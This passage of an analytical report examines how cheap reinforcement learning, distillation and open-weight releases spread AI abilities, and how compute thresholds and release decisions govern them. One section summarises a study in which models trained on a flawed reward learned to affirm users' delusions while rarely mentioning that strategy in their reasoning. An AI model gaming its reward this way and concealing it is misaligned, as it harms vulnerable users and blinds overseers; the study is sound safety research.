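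The number of traces was tiny, but finding the right problems meant generating many answers. Cai and colleagues ran the 256 attempts three times, generating 768 answers per problem. PocketRL's whole training run used 64,000 answers, enough to assess only 83 problems at that rate. The gains also depended partly on distillation, so they don't show what reinforcement learning can add by itself.

The best evidence that RL can teach a model something new comes from a small artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer from scratch on puzzles with strings of letters, so they knew exactly what its pretraining contained. In one example, the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", so "bae" can shrink to "bc" and then to "a". The model had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens,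 and the harder puzzles needed more steps than would fit if it applied one rule at a time.

Abdulsalam and colleagues gave a pretrained model 1,024 attempts at each of 80 puzzles. It solved 17.5% of the puzzles and none of the 32 hardest. After RL with only a right-or-wrong reward, the model could regularly solve such puzzles within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by going directly from "bae" to "a", a move that did not appear in its pretraining data. The researchers could rule out lucky guesses because they could check every step against the rules.

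Fine-tuning the pretrained model on its own correct answers worked faster than GRPO at first but then stalled, because correct answers can contain invalid steps and the model learned to copy those too. GRPO avoided much of this problem because it also penalises wrong answers, where invalid steps were more common.

The new methods, which combined steps, began to spread only after about 5,000 updates and became more common than single steps after about 12,500. PocketRL's main run had only 500 updates, and Dang and Ngo chose versions of Open-RS from update 50 or 100, although updates to such different models are not equivalent. The puzzles may also make the methods seem newer than they are, since the model already knew each individual step and mainly lacked space. It learned a more compact way to use those steps. A similar experiment on simplifying logic circuits with Qwen3-4B showed the same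 pattern. The learned shortcuts also worked with new variable names and on one type of circuit that the model's training had never required it to solve.

Other work reports new abilities after long or carefully staged training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites ProRL, a project on prolonged RL, which found gains on visual puzzles made of letters that the base model handled poorly. It also notes that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to tell what caused the improvement. In its own experiment, staged RL brought the model to a perfect score on a specially constructed family of problems. In a longer run described in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 more updates after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the marking ignored formatting.

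The length of training could explain much of the disagreement. In an interview with Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, the researcher Ross Taylor said that most open research on reasoning since R1 had been unhelpful because it used too little compute to see what matters. He also criticised its focus on mathematics and code. If he is right, Yue and colleagues' findings apply better to cheap and medium-sized runs than to training at large AI companies. But in Yue and colleagues' experiment, extending training from 150 to 450 updates reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

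### A small model that learns to search

Most of these studies use mathematics and models that are already good at it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) tests a different task with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model answered factual questions by searching Wikipedia, reading the results and searching again if necessary. Some questions needed several linked facts, so the model had to read the answer to its first query before it could write the second.

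The model was trained with GRPO on one set of questions and tested on seven sets totaling 51,713 questions. In the best run, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 9.2% to 35.2%. A full run cost $120 to $140. Earlier work on models of this size had needed distillation from a larger teacher. This training used none, although Alibaba has not documented how it made the starting model.

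The reward had to be more forgiving than the usual one. With a reward only for exact matches, most groups of five answers would contain five zeros and teach the model nothing. Jayadas and colleagues got better results by giving partial credit for overlapping words, using

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the model gave. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Curie", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the reward is 0.67, whereas the exact-match reward would be zero. The experiment compared three kinds of reward, with three random seeds each. In runs of the same length, the exact-match reward gave the worst results for every seed, even when the test counted only exact matches.

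This experiment shows that cheap RL can help a weak model outside mathematics, but it is consistent with either hypothesis. Better prompts had raised the model's score about elevenfold before any training, so the model already had much of the necessary skill, but it was hard to elicit. The search tool also supplied the facts, so the model had to learn only when to search and how to use the results. Jayadas and colleagues tested one answer per question, so their results can't show whether the untrained model would have succeeded within a hundred attempts. They also picked the best version of the model by its scores on the same tests, so 35.2% is probably somewhat too high.

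### What each hypothesis means for the spread of abilities

If cheap training mostly elicits ability, an ability spreads when someone releases a base model that has it, even if the model shows it only one time in twenty. The cheap training then makes the ability more convenient to use. Someone who can check answers automatically may not need that training, because they can sample the base model repeatedly and keep an answer that passes. Generating as many answers as PocketRL's training run did, 64,000, would give the base model 64 attempts at each of 1,000 problems. Training is more useful when answers can't be checked easily and the user has to rely on the first one.

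Elicitation also means a single-attempt test of a new model can badly underestimate what other people will get from it. Small teams can make a released model more reliable for a few dollars, but they can't use the same method to get far beyond its existing abilities, so their progress depends on companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek continuing to release better models.

If reinforcement learning adds ability, a model could gain abilities after its release that no affordable number of attempts would have revealed beforehand. A team with a mediocre base model could then catch up through training alone. The experiments that support this mostly used thousands of updates or carefully constructed problems, so new abilities would probably appear first among teams that can pay for long runs. They could still spread quickly afterwards, because if one team publishes its trained weights, everyone else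 can download them.

Even if RLVR mainly elicits methods a model already has, a small team with access to a stronger model's traces can use distillation to teach its own model methods it would rarely or never find by itself. Cai and colleagues needed traces for only 60 problems.

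## How soon does a frontier ability become cheap, and who can then build it?

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, the model solved 74% of AIME 2024 problems. Four months later, DeepSeek released a distilled 32-billion-parameter model that solved 72.6%. Compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights take about 16 gigabytes and fit on a single gaming graphics card. The gap probably closes fastest in competition mathematics. On broader tests, the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by three to seven months, according to recent estimates, and models that fit on one consumer card trail by six to twelve months.

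Cheaper training explains only a small part of this speed. At the rate costs have been falling, a developer with a small budget would need years to reach today's frontier by training alone. Small teams catch up within months because companies with far larger budgets release their models' weights.

### Rent, base models and algorithms

A low-cost training run can get even cheaper in three ways. GPU prices can fall, someone can release a better base model, or better algorithms can reduce the computation needed for the same training.

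The computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning GPUs doubled about every two years, according to research cited by Pilz, Heim and Brown in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar figure, 1.3 times a year. But people who rent GPUs have seen little of this gain recently. NovaSky's figures for Sky-T1 imply that an H100 cost $2.96 an hour in January 2025, and Chung and Du found an average of $3.28 across three providers in November 2026. The three quotes ranged from $2.27 to $4.89, so the price depends more on the provider than on the date. Demand may be holding prices up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

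Better base models have had a much larger effect. When Ye and colleagues trained two Qwen models of the same size on LIMO's 800 examples, the newer model scored 54 points higher on AIME 2024 than its predecessor, for about the same training cost.

The effect of algorithms is harder to isolate because a new project often also changes the base model. Oat-Zero and PocketRL allow a more direct comparison because both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

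### From $112 to $4.71

The estimated cost of training a small reasoning model to about the same level fell from $112 for Oat-Zero in March 2025 to $4.71 for PocketRL in November 2026, a factor of 24. In Chung and Du's tests, Oat-Zero averaged 45.0% and PocketRL 43.0%. Nearly all of that gap comes from AIME 2024, where Oat-Zero solved three or four more questions. On the other five tests, Oat-Zero averaged 46.9% and PocketRL 46.8%.

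Some of that saving came from using a consumer card. Chung and Du timed the same 100 updates with PocketRL and with Oat, the software behind Oat-Zero, on both types of GPU.

| Software | On an H100 | On RTX 5090s | Saving from the consumer card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oat | $13.87 | $6.42 (two cards) | 2.2-fold |
| PocketRL | $4.99 | $1.40 (one card) | 3.6-fold |

By this measure, the full PocketRL run would have cost about $17 on an H100. Better software and differences in training length account for the drop from $112 to $17, and the consumer card accounts for the further drop to $4.71. The saving from the card also depends on the software, because a 7-billion-parameter model fits on one 32-gigabyte card only with PocketRL's memory-saving methods.

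The $112 figure depends on the choice of GPU. It is the price of 27 hours on eight 40-gigabyte A100s at $0.518 per GPU-hour, less than the $0.645 Chung and Du used for an RTX 5090. At their rate for the most expensive type of A100, the same hours would cost about $400.

A 24-fold fall in cost over 20 months is about sevenfold a year, but two projects are too few to establish a trend. Other teams spent an estimated $54 to $1,077 training the same base model, and the more expensive runs were not consistently better. Neither Oat-Zero nor PocketRL was close to the frontier when it appeared, so the comparison shows only how quickly one late stage of training can become cheaper.

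### Estimates for whole models

Measuring progress over several years is difficult because most benchmarks saturate within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues got around this by combining many benchmarks into one capability score, C. They relate it to the number of operations used in training, F:

> C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more computing, and b reflects the quality of its algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the computing needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

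This estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama generations give factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. A second method, which follows the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, gives about 9. An earlier estimate, quoted in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, was 3. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, so their figure applies best to developers who train without a stronger model's help. A team that can distill from such a model could progress faster.

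Anthropic has since given some evidence from inside a leading developer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning, and one commenter points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

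Other estimates also attribute most of the progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that algorithms account for slightly more than half of the yearly rise in frontier capability, and *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% to 80%. Part of the progress comes after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index.

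### How many months free models trail the frontier

Testers measure an open-weight model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to data from the research group Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, in November 2025. The uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, so the lag for this one model is quite uncertain, and averages over several models are more reliable.

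Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* lists several such estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison with a different index. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's result for cyber capabilities.

| What testers compared | Lag in months | Date of estimate | Source |
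|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index (GLM-5.2 only) | 3.4 | June 2026 | yaroslavvb |
| Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 | August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Models that run on one consumer GPU | 6 to 12 | August 2025 | Epoch AI |

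The lag is longer on the specialised tests than on the general indexes, so the wait for a particular ability may be longer than the four-month average. The lag is also not clearly shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate for its general index was about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026.

The best open-weight models have also become harder to run. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi-K3, announced in July 2026, ranked third on one general index soon after its release. Anyone can download the model, but few people own hardware that can load it, because its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s.

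The estimate for consumer cards is the oldest in the table, but a rough check against a more recent model suggests it is still about right. Epoch AI based the estimate on what fits on a top gaming card such as the RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by April 2025, at least ten months earlier. At four bits per parameter, a 35-billion-parameter model takes about 17.5 gigabytes and fits on an RTX 5090, although compression may lower its score slightly.

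### Mathematics spreads faster than knowledge

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for specific benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Small models can also store less information, which is a likely reason DeepSeek's smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o at mathematics but not on GPQA Diamond.

At about two bits per parameter, a 1.5-billion-parameter model can store at most about 375 megabytes of information, and a trillion-parameter model about 250 gigabytes. A few general methods can solve many competition problems, but each unrelated fact needs separate storage.

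A larger model shows the same pattern. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) compares two of the company's open-weight models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Inkling-Small (276 billion).

| Test | What it involves | Inkling-Small | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions, without tools | 31.6% | 29.7% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work tasks (rating) | 1,269 | 1,238 |
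| τ³-Banking | Serving bank customers with the help of tools | 15.5% | 23.7% |

Inkling-Small also did better than Inkling at coding tasks that take many steps, while Inkling kept its lead in factual accuracy and breadth of knowledge. Inkling-Small learned partly from Inkling through on-policy distillation, then had two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding. A developer can evidently pass some skill at long tasks on to a smaller model, but the training here cost far more than a few dollars. The banking result suggests that such skill doesn't carry over to every kind of long task.

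Long tasks are hard for small models because errors accumulate. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time but can't recover from mistakes, it completes the task 36% of the time. At 99.8% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. Two models with almost the same score on short questions can therefore differ greatly on long tasks.

A search tool can make up for some missing knowledge, as in Jayadas and colleagues' experiment with a 0.8-billion-parameter model. But searching replaces recall with a multi-step task, and small models are less reliable at those.

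Using a capable model for long tasks can also cost far more than a cheap training run. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per exploit. But Epoch AI also found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. For an ability that takes many tokens, the price per token matters more than the cost of the final training run.

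### Does efficiency help small developers or large ones?

Pilz and colleagues argue that it helps both. They write the performance p that a developer gets from an investment of i dollars as

> p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where fₕ converts dollars into operations and fₐ converts operations into performance. Cheaper hardware improves fₕ and better algorithms improve fₐ. Either change has an access effect, in that a given performance costs less and more developers can afford it. It also has a performance effect, because a developer who spends as much as before gets a better model. The largest investors still reach new abilities first, even as their earlier ones spread.

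To illustrate the speed of the access effect, suppose the leader spends $100 million on a training run and a small developer spends $10,000. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year and hardware 1.3 times, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about eightfold a year. The small developer can therefore match the leader's current model in about four and a half years. By then, $100 million will also buy the leader 10,000 times as much effective compute, counting the gains in both algorithms and hardware.

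Measured lags of four to seven months are far shorter. Pilz and colleagues allow for this, noting that leaders can release their weights and so let others skip the investment. In practice, abilities spread this quickly mostly because of such releases. Cheaper training mainly determines what small teams can do with the weights once they have them.

There is also good evidence that the largest developers keep moving ahead. The best score on Epoch AI's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. The gap in spending is widening too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Because spending and efficiency are both rising, we can't tell how much of the faster progress comes from efficiency. But when the frontier moves twice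 as fast, a four-month lag means twice as large a gap in ability.

Scores on competition mathematics make small models look closer to the frontier than they are. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader's advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling, as it did with programs that read handwritten digits. The best models already score 100% on AIME 2025, so they cannot increase their lead on that test even if they improve at other things.

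Efficiency gains may also be larger for large developers. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and more in large ones. Davidson's hypothetical design saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues assume that gains are equal at every scale, because they had too little data to test this. If Davidson is right, their sixfold estimate may be too optimistic for small developers. PocketRL is an exception, because it saves memory, which helps most when a team has little memory.

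### Who can build what

An individual can now do the kind of training that took a small research team in early 2025. A beginner doesn't need to buy hardware, because the $2,500 price of an RTX 5090 would cover about 3,900 hours of renting one, enough for roughly 530 PocketRL runs. One of these cards is enough to make an existing model more reliable at a task that a program can check, but not to train a competitive base model or run the largest open-weight ones.

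A university group with a server of eight GPUs can fine-tune 32-billion-parameter models, as the s1 and LIMO teams did, and repeat its experiments enough times to trust the results. It can also pretrain a small model for several thousand dollars. For larger models, it can rent a fine-tuning service such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, where customers supply the training data or rewards and the company runs the hardware. Tinker offers Inkling-Small, whose weights alone would take 552 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Customers avoid buying the hardware and doing most of the engineering, but they depend on the company's prices, terms and choice of models.

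Companies have records of how customers do a particular job, which individuals and universities usually lack. AI Daily Brief's *Anthropic Accidentally Revealed Their Most Powerful Model Ever* (2026) describes how the coding company Cursor applied reinforcement learning to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, producing a model that reportedly beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at lower cost. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reported a similar win over OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The reports include little detail about how the companies tested their models, so they are weak evidence of general ability, but they suggest that a company can match a frontier model in a narrow area where it has good data.

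A state could afford to train a strong model from scratch. At the efficiency and rental price Luo and colleagues assume, 10²⁶ operations would take about 40 million H100-hours and cost $130 million, though actual runs are usually less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost less than $8 million on the same assumptions. As with the few-dollar runs, these prices leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. A state would also need researchers who know the current methods, and if Kaplan is right about the importance of algorithms, they would be harder to get than the GPUs.

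Everyone except governments and the largest companies depends on a few developers that release strong base models. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025 and the first months of 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight models came from three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI have released smaller ones. Developers can decide to stop releasing their best models. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the base for most of the cheap runs, offered some of its strongest models of that period only as a paid service, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so if the releases stopped, small teams would keep what they had but fall further behind as the frontier advanced.

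### When AI agents do the training research

Cheap hardware is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to train a model, but AI agents are reducing the expertise required. Chung and Du gave an agent the goal of training a competitive 7-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 5090. The agent found both of PocketRL's main methods and wrote the first version of the software. It could build on earlier research, including LoGRA's method for saving optimizer memory. Chung and Du then repeated the experiments with more models and random seeds, and reorganised the code.

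The case is striking because designing a memory-efficient optimizer normally takes specialist knowledge. Agents have also become good at the more routine work of repeating published experiments. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems reproduced published results about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. A team applying a published recipe to a new subject may soon need little more than an agent, a suitable dataset and a way to check answers.

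Human judgment still matters for telling real gains from false ones. The optimizer bug that Limozin and colleagues found went unnoticed in a widely used library for over a year, and many of the weak baselines came from experienced researchers. An agent that makes the same mistakes could produce convincing but wrong results much faster.

Agents also don't remove the need for computing power, because someone has to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

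> progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

If agents gave a team ten times as much research labour but its computing stayed the same, the team would progress about 3.5 times as fast. To progress ten times as fast, it would also need ten times the computing. Tadepalli uses this argument to question an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI itself accounts for 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Allowing for the extra computing that Anthropic probably added reduces that share to less than half.

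The model's exponents are assumptions, but it suggests why agents might not help small teams catch up. A large developer can give its agents thousands of GPUs for experiments, while a university group soon runs out of them. Small teams gain most where experiments are cheap, as in PocketRL, where a full test of an idea costs a few dollars.

### What outside safety researchers gain

Cheap training also lets researchers outside the large companies study how models go wrong. To see how a bad reward changes a model, they need to train a model on that reward, which they usually can't do with a closed model.

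*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward instead of doing the intended task. The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters. In one experiment, the reward favoured agreeing with users' delusions, but only if the user trusted AI. Models trained on this reward by reinforcement learning rarely mentioned the strategy in their reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll then left the model's weights alone and had another AI system rewrite its instructions to increase the same reward. The resulting instructions described the strategy openly, so a person could find and delete it.

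The main comparison used 24 reinforcement learning runs. PocketRL's run on a model of similar size cost $23.53, so 24 would cost about $565. The same amount of training would cost about $2,500 with the next-cheapest software that Chung and Du tested. These estimates are rough because the runs differ in length, and they exclude fees for the commercial models that graded the answers. Even so, a student project could afford a sum of that order.

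Results from such models may not carry over to the strongest ones. Some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only in more capable models, and outside researchers can't run retraining experiments at that level until a comparable open-weight model comes out, currently about four to seven months later.

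## What can still be controlled when training costs a few dollars?

A training run like PocketRL's, which takes 7.3 hours on one rented gaming card, is too small for a regulator to notice. The expensive work around it is easier to control: releasing a base model, providing a teacher model for distillation, and running a strong model at scale, which requires many chips. Governments can also prepare for the abilities that spread anyway. The decision to release a base model probably matters most, because the base model largely determines what a few dollars of training can bring out, and nobody can take the weights back once they are released.

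### How far a cheap run falls below the legal thresholds

Lawmakers mostly identify advanced models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York draw their line at 10²⁶. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a formula for estimating their own total:

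> C = N × L × H × U

The number of operations in a training run is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of processors, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of each processor, and U the share of that speed the run achieves. PocketRL's main run used one processor, an RTX 5090, for 26,280 seconds. That card can do at most about 210 trillion operations a second in ordinary 16-bit training, so even at full speed the run used no more than about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the card had been as fast as an H100, which peaks at 989 trillion operations a second, the limit would still be only 2.6 × 10¹⁹.

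| Training run or legal line | Operations | Multiple of the PocketRL run |
|---|---|---|
| PocketRL, 7B (upper bound) | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 18,000 |
| Pretraining of Qwen2.5-1.5B (estimate) | 1.7 × 10²³ | 30,000 |
| Pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 (estimate) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 600,000 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1.8 million |
| Frontier model in California and New York | 10²⁶ | 18 million |

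The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 counts only the 37 billion parameters used for each token. Training R1 added about 5% to V3's GPU-hours, so even R1, the teacher model behind Open-RS and Tina, appears to fall below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can still designate a model below that threshold on other grounds.

### How the laws treat people who modify a model

The AI Act places duties on a model's "provider" but does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes one. The European Commission sets an indicative threshold of one-third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Even the lower figure equals about 6,000 PocketRL runs, which would cost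 at least $28,000 on the same card. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

Compute is a weak measure of how much a modification matters. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a far better reasoner, using little compute compared with V3's training. An outside company doing the same work would have stayed well below the guidelines' threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines allow some flexibility, because the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

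Distillation creates a larger gap. When a developer estimates whether a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission's method includes the compute used to generate private training data, even for samples the developer discards. It excludes the compute used to train the teacher or to generate publicly accessible data. The count for DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model would therefore leave out the training of V3 and R1, by far the largest share of the compute behind it. A student model can gain much of its teacher's ability while its official compute total hardly rises.

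*California SB 53* (2025) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model. However, it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model, so a small team that fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not seem to qualify. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

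New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced the original compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test and cut the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

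### Is it a flaw that the thresholds miss cheap runs?

The laws don't aim to cover every capable model, so missing a run as small as PocketRL isn't a flaw. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A threshold low enough to include PocketRL would cover anyone who trained a model overnight on a gaming graphics card, and enforcing it would mean monitoring home computers. It would also achieve little if, as most of the evidence suggests, a run of this size mainly brings out abilities that the base model already had.

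More seriously, the thresholds may miss models at the frontier. By Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records. SB 53 would not count such a model as a frontier model, so the company would not have to publish a transparency report when releasing it, even if larger models made the company a frontier developer. The gap also grows with time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate with wide uncertainty, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

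Lowering the compute threshold regularly would help, but the rules would also cover more models with no unusual abilities. A revenue test avoids that but can miss a well-funded company with few customers. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and is looking for other criteria. California has ordered a yearly review of its definitions from 2027. Its legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks that need further legislation.

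Compute thresholds are still useful because developers can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once it exists. The thresholds work best for deciding which developers must test their models and share information. The EU's AI Office gained authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

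### The decision to release base weights

A developer has full control over a model's weights until it publishes them. Later fine-tuning can weaken an open model's safeguards, so a developer has to judge a release by what the model could do without them.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company did this in 2026 for Inkling and Inkling-Small. It tested the models for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and for their ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Four outside organisations then examined different risks:

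| Outside tester | What it examined |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including children |
| FAR.AI | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being in a test |

The company also tested versions without safeguards and found that they provided no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open-weight models offered. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

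The next model had a more gradual release. When Thinking Machines announced it on 5 November in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could already fine-tune it through the company's Tinker service, but its weights were still private. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside testing was complete. On Tinker, the company can watch for misuse and withdraw access. A hosted service like this provides many of the benefits of open weights and lets the developer correct a mistake.

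This approach focuses on assessing the base model, where checks can still change the outcome. One careful assessment covers thousands of later fine-tuning runs that nobody could check one by one. For now, though, the developer decides whether its own model passes. Comparison with existing models also becomes a weaker safety test with each release. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, small increases in danger can add up to a large one. Thinking Machines acknowledges that matching existing models isn't sufficient evidence of safety and says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. It has yet to publish the evidence it would require to move from one stage to the next.

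A single developer's caution also has little effect if a competitor releases a similar model. Voluntary testing protects the public only to the extent that all developers of the strongest open models do it, including those in China.

Developers could also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. Thinking Machines points to early research in which removing documents about weapons from the pretraining data lowered scores on tests of dangerous abilities and left unrelated skills intact. If this works reliably, cheap reinforcement learning would have much less to bring out. Filtering would make misuse harder but not impossible, because a strong model might work out some of what the developer removed, and a user could supply missing facts through a search tool or further training.

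### Limiting access to teachers

Developers of closed models can make distillation harder by hiding the reasoning traces that make the best training data, as OpenAI did with o1. They can also withhold the token probabilities that standard on-policy distillation needs. Their terms of use generally forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs, which gives the developers grounds to close accounts or sue.

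In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A company can look for patterns on that scale, such as many accounts that send similar requests. Small projects are much harder to spot. The s1 team sent Gemini 59,000 questions, less than half a percent of the number of exchanges in Anthropic's accusation.

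These limits have some effect because a student model's results depend heavily on its teacher. A company that can't copy the best closed models may have to spend more on its own research or wait for a good open teacher, and that delay could matter at the frontier.

For few-dollar projects, the limits hardly matter because strong open-weight teachers already exist. Anyone can download R1 and read its full traces, and its licence allows distillation. Well-funded American companies use such models too. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. If a company distils a closed model and releases the copy, later teams can train on the copy's outputs without going through the original developer.

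Hiding reasoning traces also has a drawback for safety, because users and outside researchers lose a way to check how a model reached an answer. The developer gains protection mainly against commercial competitors. Hiding traces is therefore easier to justify for the few most capable models than for models whose abilities are already available elsewhere.

### Chips and the cost of running models at scale

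Chips are easier to count than files, and frontier training needs many of them. At half of peak speed, which the European Commission assumes in its examples, 10²⁶ operations would take about 23,000 H100s 100 days. A government can find a data centre of that size, require its owner to report large training runs, or block the sale of chips to it. PocketRL, by contrast, needs one gaming graphics card of a kind sold in shops.

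Chip controls can slow the development of new base models but not the cheap training that follows a release. Their effect on base models also depends on the size of the model. Luo and colleagues pretrained Puro-2B on at most 96 consumer graphics cards, so a government that wanted to prevent small models from being built would have to control ordinary gaming hardware.

Running models is a more promising point of control than training them, because serious misuse may require long tasks or many copies of a model. Kimi-K3 fills the memory of 18 H100s even when compressed. A criminal group would probably have to rent them, and a cloud company can check who its customers are and close their accounts. According to Epoch AI, turning a Firefox fix into a working exploit with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000, so a thousand exploits would cost roughly $1 million.

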